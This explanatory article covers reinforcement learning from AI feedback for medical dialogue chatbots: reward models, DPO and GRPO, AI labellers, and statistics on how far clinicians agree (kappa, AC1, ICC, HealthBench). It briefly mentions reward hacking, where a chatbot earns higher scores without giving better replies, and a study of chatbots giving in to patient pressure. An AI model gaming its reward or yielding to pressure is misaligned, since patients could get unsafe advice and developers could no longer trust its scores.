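# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback in medical dialogue: label reliability and human oversight

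## How AI feedback takes the place of clinicians' labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way to train chatbots in which a language model, instead of a person, judges their replies. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. Clinicians would be the natural judges for a chatbot that talks with patients, but their time is scarce and expensive, so developers have begun to use language models for some of the judging.

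A single judgement of this kind is a label. The AI labeller is the language model that supplies the labels. The chatbot in training, which technical papers call the policy, is the chatbot whose behaviour the labels change.

### From two replies to a trained chatbot

A patient might write that her lips have been swollen since the morning and that she started lisinopril two weeks ago, and ask whether this is normal. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug. ACE inhibitors occasionally cause angioedema, a swelling of the deeper tissues that can spread to the tongue and throat and close the airway.

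The chatbot produces two candidate replies. Reply A is long and kind. It explains that many people react mildly to a new medicine, suggests an antihistamine, and recommends calling the doctor's office tomorrow. Reply B is short and rather blunt. It says to take no more tablets, get emergency care now, and call an ambulance if the tongue swells or breathing or swallowing becomes difficult. A clinician marks B as better. The message, the two replies and the clinician's mark form a preference pair.

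By this stage the chatbot has been trained on a very large body of text and then on example answers to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and there is rarely one correct text for qualities such as tone or safety. These are reasons to collect comparisons rather than more example answers.

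Thousands of preference pairs go into training a reward model. This is usually a language model with its final layer removed and a new one attached that outputs a single number, the reward *r*, for any reply to any message. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

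Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means making this loss small across all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(B) − r(A))

If the reward model gives both replies the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores B two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores A two points higher, the loss is 2.13, and the training step shifts the scores strongly in the other direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every reply would not change it.

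The formula also gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how much harm a bad reply could do, unless the developer gives the more dangerous pairs more weight. A pair in which one reply could lead to the patient's death counts as much as a pair in which one reply is slightly warmer.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies to many messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies with higher scores. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

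average of [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives reply *y*, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot becomes twenty times as likely as the starting model to give a reply, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the reply loses about 0.3 points of reward. Averaged over the chatbot's replies, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

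The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for text resembling its training data. Without the penalty, the chatbot is more likely to earn higher scores without giving better replies, a problem called reward hacking. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the chatbot from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies. Medical projects have adopted the same method unchanged. In *PrivMedChat*, for example, Bhujel (2026) trains a medical chatbot with this loop, loss and penalty.

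### Two common shortcuts: DPO and GRPO

The full procedure is cumbersome because it uses several large models at once and the chatbot has to keep generating new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues simplified it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model.

Their argument starts from a known result. For any given reward, the best possible chatbot under the drift penalty gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that expression gives the reward in terms of the chatbot itself: β times log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the patient's message. Both replies answer the same message, so when Bradley-Terry takes the difference, the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

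loss = −log σ( β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] − β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] )

When a label prefers reply B to reply A, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot to raise the probability of B relative to A. Pairs that the chatbot currently ranks opposite to the label produce the largest updates. DPO can run on a fixed file of labelled pairs, which makes it attractive to small medical teams.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves effort elsewhere. Older reinforcement learning methods for chatbots usually train an additional model, often as large as the chatbot, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether a reply did better or worse than usual. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, replaces that estimate with a group average. The chatbot writes several answers to one question (64 in the original experiments), each gets a score,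 and the algorithm works with

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

This is simple and takes little compute, but a reply's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the rest of the group. If four replies to the lisinopril message all fail to mention emergency care and score 1, 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, the average is 1.25 and the reply with 2 points gets an advantage of about 1.7. Training will then make that reply more likely, even though it is still dangerous. GRPO can reinforce a good reply only if the chatbot happens to produce one.

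### Where a language model can replace the clinician

These formulas don't depend on who supplied the label, so a developer can replace the clinician with a language model in more than one place without changing the rest.

The most direct method is to have the AI choose between two replies, A and B. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the AI labeller receives instructions, the conversation and both replies, and should then output "1" for the first reply or "2" for the second. The researchers record the probability of each digit instead of taking the likelier one. Because order alone can sway the result, they repeat the query with the replies reversed and average the two results. If the labeller gives B a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.9 in the other, the label for B is 0.8, and the reward model trains on that probability.

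A language model can also score one reply at a time. Lee and colleagues asked a model to rate each reply from 1 to 10 and used the probability-weighted average directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Newer systems tend to replace the single rating with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer, and most conversations with patients are tasks of this kind.

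AI labelling still needs written criteria, and a language model can write these too. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, first expressed doctors' preferences as flowcharts and converted these into rules for the labeller. In a later version, language-model agents drew up the dialogue flow for each patient's condition with much less expert input. This version did better on simulated patient examinations than the other AI-labelling methods they tried. It also means that clinicians, instead of judging replies, at most check the criteria the software uses to judge them.

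Bhujel builds preference pairs without judging any replies. It treats real physicians' replies from a dialogue collection as the better ones and has a language model, told to act as a non-expert, write the worse ones. This yields between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs with no new clinician labels, but it assumes that the physician's reply was the better of the two.

### Early results on general tasks

The idea comes from work that had little to do with medicine. In *Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without being evasive. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to randomly drawn principles, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Then a language model compared pairs of answers under a randomly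 drawn principle, and the team used its choices to train a reward model.

AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness, with 182,831 comparisons, while humans still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both. However, too much training produced stock phrases, such as telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to all sorts of hostile prompts. In a mental health chatbot, this habit could easily be mistaken for empathy.

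In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared training on AI labels (RLAIF) with training on human labels (RLHF), using summaries of Reddit posts and general dialogue. Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred each about equally often. They judged 88% of RLAIF replies harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF replies. Part of the gain on summaries came from their greater length. After a statistical correction for length, the preference rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, but the two methods remained tied.

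The AI labeller agreed with human choices on 78% of the summary pairs, and people in that dataset agree with one another on roughly 73 to 77%. The comparison somewhat favours the labeller, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident.

Later work was more cautious. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) noted that popular RLAIF recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the example answers and a stronger model, GPT-4, to give the feedback. GPT-4's feedback did improve models that had learned from GPT-3.5's answers, usually by more than ten percentage points. But for every base model in the study, simply imitating GPT-4's answers worked as well or better, even though GPT-4 also judged the final results, which should if anything have favoured the models trained on its feedback. Much of the apparent benefit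 of AI feedback therefore came from learning from a stronger model, and a medical team that reports a gain from RLAIF ought to show that imitating the stronger model's answers would not have produced the same gain.

Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats a small set of human labels and a larger set of AI labels as coming from two different sources of preference, and finds that correcting for the AI labeller's bias works better than simply pooling the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models use it as a guide for labelling far more pairs. The process then searches for more pairs like those the reward model gets wrong. Practice has thus moved towards using human labels to guide and check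 AI labels.

### A small medical example: Gaokerena-R

In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (August 2026) used RLAIF on a modest budget. They set out to build Persian-language medical models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. For Gaokerena-R, they started from Aya-Expanse-8B, a general multilingual model, and gave it medical exam questions translated into Persian.

Whenever the small model answered wrongly, its answer became the rejected half of a preference pair. About 19 times in 20, a larger DeepSeek reasoning model received the correct answer and wrote an explanation leading to it, which became the preferred half. Otherwise, the larger model only pointed out the conceptual mistake, and the small model's second attempt became the preferred half if it was correct. The team collected around 11,000 pairs and used them to train the small model with DPO.

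On a translated medical knowledge test, Gaokerena-R scored 52.98% and its base model 46.64%, but the two were tested differently. Gaokerena-R reasoned step by step, answered each question five times and took the majority answer, with the base model as tie-breaker, while the base model answered once, directly. When both answered directly, Gaokerena-R scored 46.28%, slightly below the base model. The voting procedure also takes about three minutes per question instead of ten seconds. The gain therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of extra attempts. The objection of Sharma and colleagues about imitation also applies here, because nearly all the preferred answers came from the larger model.

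The project is also very different from a consultation. An exam question contains all the facts and has an answer key, so nobody had to judge whether a reply suited a patient. Ghassabi and colleagues state that the models are not good enough for clinical use.

### Why developers want the substitution

The obvious reason to replace clinicians' labels with AI feedback is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so labeling 100,000 pairs would cost about $6,000 with AI and $67,000 with humans. The human figure is for an ordinary annotation service. If a doctor who costs $100 an hour needs three minutes per pair, each label costs $5, and 100,000 pairs would take $500,000 and 5,000 hours of work. For a narrow specialty or a less widely used language, there may not be enough willing experts at any price.

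AI feedback is also faster to update when a guideline changes. A team can edit the AI labeller's instructions and rerun it overnight, whereas it may have to collect many human labels again. Bai and colleagues gave this speed as one of their original reasons for using AI feedback.

Privacy is a less clear argument for AI labelling. Real conversations between doctors and patients contain sensitive details, and Bhujel warns that a model can memorise and later leak them, even from data without names. With an AI labeller that runs inside a hospital, no outside annotator has to read patients' messages, but using one that runs on a company's servers means sending those messages outside the hospital. Ghassabi and colleagues wanted to solve this problem with small local models.

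### What is different in medicine

The favourable early comparisons came from tasks where the person judging had all the information needed to judge. Lee and colleagues describe a summary that gave a Reddit author's age as 20, which the post did not say. Anyone can catch that error by reading the post. The woman with swollen lips has nothing comparable to check reply A against. She may well prefer it if it is friendly and fluent, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that it is right.

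The better reply may also depend on facts that nobody has asked for yet. If a patient writes only that her lips are swollen, the best reply might be to ask about her breathing and any new medicines, but a labeller that rewards complete answers would give that question a low score. Dou and colleagues stress that patients often do not know which details matter and need the doctor to ask. They therefore added three rounds of simulated conversation to each candidate reply, so that the labeller could compare what each reply led to. They also report that GPT-4's preferences differed markedly from those of physicians, and that general goals like fluency and safety are too crude because a doctor's strategy changes with the patient's condition.

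Overall agreement can hide the worst errors because they are rare. If one pair in 500 concerns an emergency, a labeller could get every emergency wrong and still agree with clinicians on 99.8% of all pairs. Lee and colleagues, whose results helped make RLAIF credible, wrote that in fields such as medicine, human experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies should remain the "gold standard".

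A developer who wants to depart from that advice has to test separately whether the AI labeller's judgments match those of clinicians and how a chatbot behaves after training on them. When Lee and colleagues gave their labeller better instructions, its agreement with human raters rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on the improved labels matched human choices less often than the one trained on the old labels (74.2% against 77.9%), so choosing by reward model accuracy alone would have selected the worse system.

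## Measuring how far clinicians agree with one another

Lee and colleagues could treat 78% agreement between their AI labeller and human raters as a good result because they knew that people agreed with one another on only about 73 to 77% of similar pairs of responses. If people had agreed on 95%, 78% would have been poor. A medical team needs to know how often clinicians agree with one another before it can judge an AI labeller, and it can find out only by having several clinicians rate the same replies independently.

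Clinicians often agree with one another less than outsiders expect. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance, and only 48% on borderline cases. Unlike a biopsy slide, a chatbot's reply to a stranger often doesn't contain the evidence a clinician needs to judge it.

### Raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and ICC

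Suppose two clinicians each read 1,000 chatbot replies and mark every reply safe or unsafe. Each flags 50 as unsafe, and 20 of those are the same replies. Both clinicians therefore flag 20 replies, each flags another 30 alone, and 920 get no flag. Raw agreement is the share of replies with matching marks:

p₀ = (20 + 920) / 1,000 = 0.94

Most of that 94% comes from the many replies that nobody flagged. Two clinicians who each flagged 50 replies at random would already agree on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

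kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The chance term pₑ, calculated from each clinician's own flagging rate, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand through disagreements. The two clinicians disagree on 60 replies, which is 63% of the 95 disagreements expected by chance.

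Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term, based on the average flagging rate *q*:

AC1 = (p₀ − c) / (1 − c), where c = 2q(1 − q)

With *q* at 0.05, *c* is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.845 / 0.905, or about 0.93. On the usual verbal scale for kappa, agreement on the same 1,000 replies is "fair" by kappa (0.37) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.93).

The gap arises because the two statistics define chance agreement differently. Kappa's chance term treats every mark as a guess made at the clinician's usual rate. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that when two experts mark most cases the same way because they correctly recognise them, kappa gives them no credit. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed instead that raters guess only when they are unsure. His chance term never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High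 Prevalence* explains, and it shrinks as one category becomes rare, while kappa's grows towards 1.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied both measures to diagnoses of personality disorder. One pair of raters agreed that seven of eight patients did not have avoidant personality disorder, and only one of them diagnosed it in the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86. The paper recommends AC1, but a kappa of 0 is defensible here because no patient received the diagnosis from both raters, so the data held no evidence that they could recognise the disorder in the same person.

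AC1 has the opposite weakness, which shows up when the numbers in the example change:

| Two clinicians, 1,000 replies | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Shared flags as a share of each clinician's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flags each, 20 shared | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
| 50 flags each, none shared | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 500 flags each, 470 shared | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |

Clinicians who never flagged the same reply would still have an AC1 of 0.89, so the verbal labels designed for kappa mean little when applied to AC1. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports a real case in which one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 94.0% of decisions (kappa 0.71, AC1 0.93) but endorsed only 75% of the decisions that the senior rater had endorsed.

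A developer can use raw agreement to estimate how often a second clinician would have given a different label. Kappa is a better measure of whether clinicians pick out the same replies, but it falls when unsafe replies are rare, so kappas are hard to compare across datasets with different shares of unsafe replies. A low kappa with a high AC1 indicates that the low agreement is in the rare category. The last column of the table may matter most for safety labels. It shows what Vanbelle and colleagues call positive agreement, which is the number of shared flags divided by the average number of flags per rater. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports positive agreement of 0.25 and negative agreement of 0.97 for findings outside the lungs.

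The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the appropriate measure of agreement for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for empathy. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) describe it in *Intraclass correlation* as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When clinicians rate chatbot replies, the variance of interest comes from real differences between the replies, and the rest comes from the raters and from error. An ICC of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the replies.

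Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count a constant gap between raters as disagreement. If one clinician scores every reply exactly one point lower than another, the consistency version is a perfect 1, while the absolute-agreement version is lower. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when raters differ in strictness. Every version falls when the replies are very similar, because the same amount of rater error is then larger relative to the differences between replies.

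### HealthBench and its disputed cases

Much of what researchers know about physicians' agreement on chatbot replies comes from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians had worked in 60 countries and that the conversations, most of them written by language models, fall under seven themes.

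*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a scheme in which each criterion has a text and a point value from −10 to +10, and a grader marks it as met or not met. For the woman with swollen lips, a criterion might award ten points for telling her to get emergency care now. Points add up across criteria, so smaller merits can partly offset a serious omission.

To test its AI grader, OpenAI also had physicians mark whether replies met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these 60,896 marks, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one reply in one conversation. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, so the observed 77.5% corresponds to a kappa a little under 0.4.

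The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the variation in the marks among its sources. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, meaning that few were generally strict or lenient. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria more easily than others. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians hardly changed the overall rate of disagreement.

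The 81.8% of variation that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise tied to particular cases also includes real differences between replies that both physicians noticed, because their model has no term for the individual reply. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half the share of pairs in which the two physicians gave different marks, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement between physicians makes up around 60% of the variation, and shared perception of good and bad replies makes up a little over 20%, in addition to what the criterion explains.

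The most useful result is that graders disagreed more often when information was missing or unclear, but hardly more often when the medicine itself was uncertain. A separate group of physicians had tagged some conversations as lacking context or being ambiguously worded, and others as involving real medical uncertainty that no further question would resolve. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only real medical uncertainty, and 28.0% of those with missing or unclear information (odds ratio 2.55 relative to no uncertainty).

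When medicine has no settled answer, two physicians can agree that a reply should say so. But if a patient mentions only swollen lips, one physician may picture a mild reaction and the other a closing airway, and they will then grade the same reply differently. Asking the patient for more detail, or writing fuller test conversations, could remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, since these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagree.

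Other features predicted disagreement even less well. A model using the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and similar surface features scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. Disagreement did not differ reliably between medical specialties. A developer therefore can't easily pick out the replies on which physicians will disagree.

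### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

HealthBench graders made narrow yes-or-no decisions. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a broader task in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote mental health messages of varying severity and directness, collected 360 replies from four language models, and asked each psychiatrist to score every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes. They did not know which model had written each reply.

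The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on every factor under the guideline the team used, which classes ICC values below 0.40 as poor. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for whether the reply respected the limits of an AI's role, to 0.295, for active listening. Most replies scored high for safety, and this lack of spread lowers the ICC, but it can't explain the whole result because the psychiatrists' raw scores also differed widely.

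The paper describes disagreement as worst on suicide and self-harm. This claim is based on the average distance of scores from their mean, since the team did not report an ICC for each topic. The distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher figure than those on suicide, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale.

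When psychiatrists A and C disagreed, A also usually gave the higher score: A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On respect for an AI's limits, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

In interviews after the rating, the raters described different priorities, which may explain why they disagreed. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if a reply avoided it. B cared most about whether the person would stay in the conversation and seek help, so B counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed cultural context. C also gave high marks for limits only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A thought it enough for the chatbot to avoid posing as a therapist and to suggest professional help. B pointed out that there is no objective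 test, like a blood test, for a good response.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that averaging them yields a score that matches no psychiatrist's view. The interviews make this plausible, but the study had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so the differences could reflect the person rather than the philosophy. In a small panel, one unusual rater can strongly affect measured agreement. In a hypothetical example that Vanbelle and colleagues use, five obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces, and leaving out the one who calls far more of them abnormal raises kappa from 0.45 to 0.75.

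The paper also describes its harm scores inconsistently. In the methods, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, a higher harm score means more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so C found the replies either the most dangerous or the least, and whether C was consistently demanding depends on which description is right. The team presents the study as proof that such disagreement can exist, and wants it replicated with other panels before anyone draws broader conclusions.

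### Is the disagreement noise or a difference of values?

The usual treatment of disagreement is to average it away. If clinicians are all trying to measure the same quality and make independent mistakes, the mistakes cancel. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters from the ICC of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Ratings of respect for an AI's limits have an ICC of 0.087 for one psychiatrist. The formula gives 0.22 for the average of three, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. It would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. When all factors are pooled, the ICC for one psychiatrist is 0.269, and it would take nine to reach 0.75.

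But a reliable average can still combine incompatible standards. If half of those 32 psychiatrists graded like A and half like C, the typical reply would reliably get about a 3. Adding raters makes the average more stable whether they disagree because of noise or because of different values, so a stable average doesn't show which is the cause. To distinguish them, researchers can check whether raters contradict their own earlier ratings, whether the differences between raters always run in the same direction, and whether those differences remain after discussion.

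Some of this evidence suggests that disagreement is noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread a borderline biopsy confirmed their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Discussion can also resolve many disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records, and their answers matched directly on 326. When the team reviewed the disputed answers, it judged 39% to be equivalent, another 36% to differ in clinically unimportant ways, and only 8% to be clinically significant disagreements. However, these questions could be answered from the records, unlike most questions about what makes a good reply to a patient.

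The small share of variation due to the physician in HealthBench suggests that physicians differ little in overall strictness, but it does not establish that their disagreement is noise. A physician who is strict about emergency advice and relaxed about disclaimers could have the same overall pass rate as a colleague with the opposite priorities. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, the share of variation they had assigned to the criterion fell by half. This suggests that personal standards account for perhaps 8% of the variation, although most of the disagreement still had no visible pattern. Neither they nor Jafari and colleagues had anyone rate the same reply twice, so nobody knows how much of the remainder is due to physicians rating inconsistently.

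Agreement also depends heavily on what clinicians are asked to judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and judged whether the chatbot had given in to the patient's pressure, with a kappa of 0.94. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.66 on whether an answer was correct, but an agreement of only 0.21 on how difficult the question was. Two clinicians who independently rated the safety of replies in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had a kappa of 0.47. Their AC1 was barely higher, at 0.50, so the rarity of one category did little to lower the kappa.

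Whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI is a factual question on which A and C would presumably agree almost every time, but they disagree about how much it should count. A single score for "limits" combines the two. With a narrower criterion, the clinicians could grade the fact reliably, and their disagreement about its importance would be visible in the points assigned to it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion between raters would help, since one of them would have to give up a clinical conviction, but scoring the two parts separately would not require that.

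Averaging can fail even when people's values don't clash. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes people whose judgements of harm shift with the way a question is framed, mostly towards permissiveness. Asking more people does not cancel out errors that lean the same way. Where the differences do reflect values, pooling them means deciding whose view counts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. A minority of psychiatrists with C's standards would have little influence on a reward model trained on majority labels.

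### What "as well as doctors agree with each other" means

Developers often defend an AI labeller by pointing out that it agrees with doctors as often as doctors agree with each other, as OpenAI does for HealthBench's AI grader. This comparison is meaningful if doctors disagree because of random errors. Suppose each doctor judges 85% of replies correctly and their errors are independent. Two doctors will then agree on 74.5% of replies (0.85² + 0.15²). An AI labeller that also agrees with each doctor on 74.5% of replies, and whose errors are independent of theirs, is about as accurate as a doctor.

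The comparison is unfair when the AI is compared with a panel and each doctor with a single colleague. With the same numbers, the majority vote of three doctors is right 94% of the time, and an AI labeller only as accurate as one doctor would agree with that vote on 81% of replies. It would seem better than the doctors because two doctors agree with each other on only 74.5% of replies.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in software ratings. For code readability, an AI judge's agreement with the panel's median was 0.28, while human raters' agreement with one another was 0.23. The human figure rose to 0.40 when each human was instead compared with the median of the others. On items that humans disputed, the AI and a human rater put in its place both seemed far better than the other raters, by similar margins, because choosing items on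 which those raters disagree makes them look bad. The fair comparison holds out one clinician at a time and needs at least four raters per item to work well, but 94% of HealthBench cases have two.

If psychiatrists disagree because their values differ, it may mean little that an AI labeller agrees with them better than they agree with each other. Where A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, a labeller that gives it 3 is one point from each, while they are two points apart, yet it applies a standard that neither of them holds. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with cases where several ratings may be correct, and warns that the usual practice of comparing an AI judge with one "gold" label can then mislead. A developer would have to name the clinicians, or the standard, that the labeller is supposed to match.

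A model that matches the level of agreement among physicians on one task may not match it on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) measured physicians' agreement separately on five clinical tasks, and no single base model matched it on all five.

The choice of statistic matters just as much. In the example of the 1,000 replies, an AI labeller that marked every reply safe would miss all 80 replies that at least one clinician considered unsafe. It would still agree with each clinician on 95% of replies, one percentage point more than the clinicians agree with each other. Its AC1 would also be higher than theirs, at 0.95, but its kappa would be zero.

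## Turning clinical judgement into instructions for an AI labeller

An AI labeller judges replies by the standard in its instructions. Where the instructions leave something open, its verdict depends on preferences the model picked up in training. A developer therefore needs a written clinical standard that covers even the points on which psychiatrists such as A and C disagree. To produce one, the developer has to decide what question the labeller should answer about each reply and who should supply the clinical content.

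### Pairs, scores and criteria

The simplest instruction is to choose the better of two replies. Raters don't need a common scale for this, because a strict clinician and a lenient one can both prefer reply B for the woman with swollen lips even if they would give it different marks. But the label doesn't record why B was preferred or by how much, and two raters may easily choose differently when both replies are passable. If neither reply mentions emergency care, one of them is still labelled as preferred.

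Scoring each reply separately lets the labeller mark both as bad. But one rater's 3 may be another's 4, as it was for the psychiatrists. A single score also hides trade-offs, because a warm tone can offset a missing warning without anyone noticing.

The labeller can instead check each reply against a rubric, one criterion at a time. A clinician can compare each verdict with the reply, see which criterion the reply failed, and change a criterion's weight without relabelling anything. This suits medicine well, but somebody has to write the right criteria for each case, and a reply gets no credit for anything the rubric leaves out.

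Pairs and criteria can also be combined. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask which of two replies does better on one named criterion, and train a reward model on the answers with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. A pair with seven criteria becomes seven training examples, and the reward model can learn that reply A is kinder while reply B is safer. Without the criteria, the reward model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.2% on pairs and from 90.3% to 81.3% on safety. The size of the safety effect is uncertain, because the paper's main results put the full model's safety accuracy at 87 to 89%. The test set also consists of criterion-by-criterion judgements, which favours a model trained on such judgements. On UltraMedical, a medical preference benchmark from another group, a model trained with the criteria scored 83.6%, about three points above one trained on the original labels.

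### Three ways to label 4,000 pairs

In October 2024, Dou and colleagues published the first extended study of AI feedback for medical dialogue. They began with 4,000 unlabelled pairs. Each contained the start of a real online consultation in Chinese, the doctor's next reply, an alternative written by ChatGPT, and three more rounds of conversation after each reply. They labelled the pairs in three ways and used DPO to train the same small model, Baichuan2-7B, on each set of labels.

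The first method used GPT-4's bare preference. GPT-4 chose the better reply or called the two equal, and the team dropped the ties.

The second method started from a flowchart of an outpatient consultation, which the team turned into rules. Some rules set goals that a doctor has to reach in order, and others set constraints on how to reach them. GPT-4 scored each reply against each rule, with 0 for not following it, 1 for partly and 2 for fully, after seeing five examples per rule. The reply's total is a weighted sum:

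score = Σ wᵣ · sᵣ

Here *sᵣ* is the score on rule *r* and *wᵣ* is its weight. In one version all the weights were equal. In the other, the weight of a rule depended on whether the reply had followed the rules that come before it:

wᵣ = (0.1 for each earlier step missed) × (0.8 for each constraint on the step broken)

A step counts as missed, and a constraint as broken, if its score is below 0.5, so partial compliance is enough to pass. If nothing is missed or broken, the weight is 1.

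Suppose the flowchart has three steps: ask about symptoms, recommend tests, and give a diagnosis. One reply only asks good questions and scores 2, 0 and 0. Another skips the questions, recommends a test and names a disease, and scores 0, 2 and 2. With equal weights, the second reply wins 4 to 2. With dependency weights, its test and diagnosis count for only a tenth of their scores because it skipped the questions, so it loses 0.4 to 2. The team discarded pairs whose totals differed by less than 1 because it believed wider gaps gave more accurate labels. It would have kept this pair, whose totals differ by 1.6.

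The flowchart method also took account of the further rounds of conversation. It scored the doctor's later turns in the same way and added them to the total, with a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1:

total = score(reply) + d · score(next turn) + d² · score(turn after that) + …

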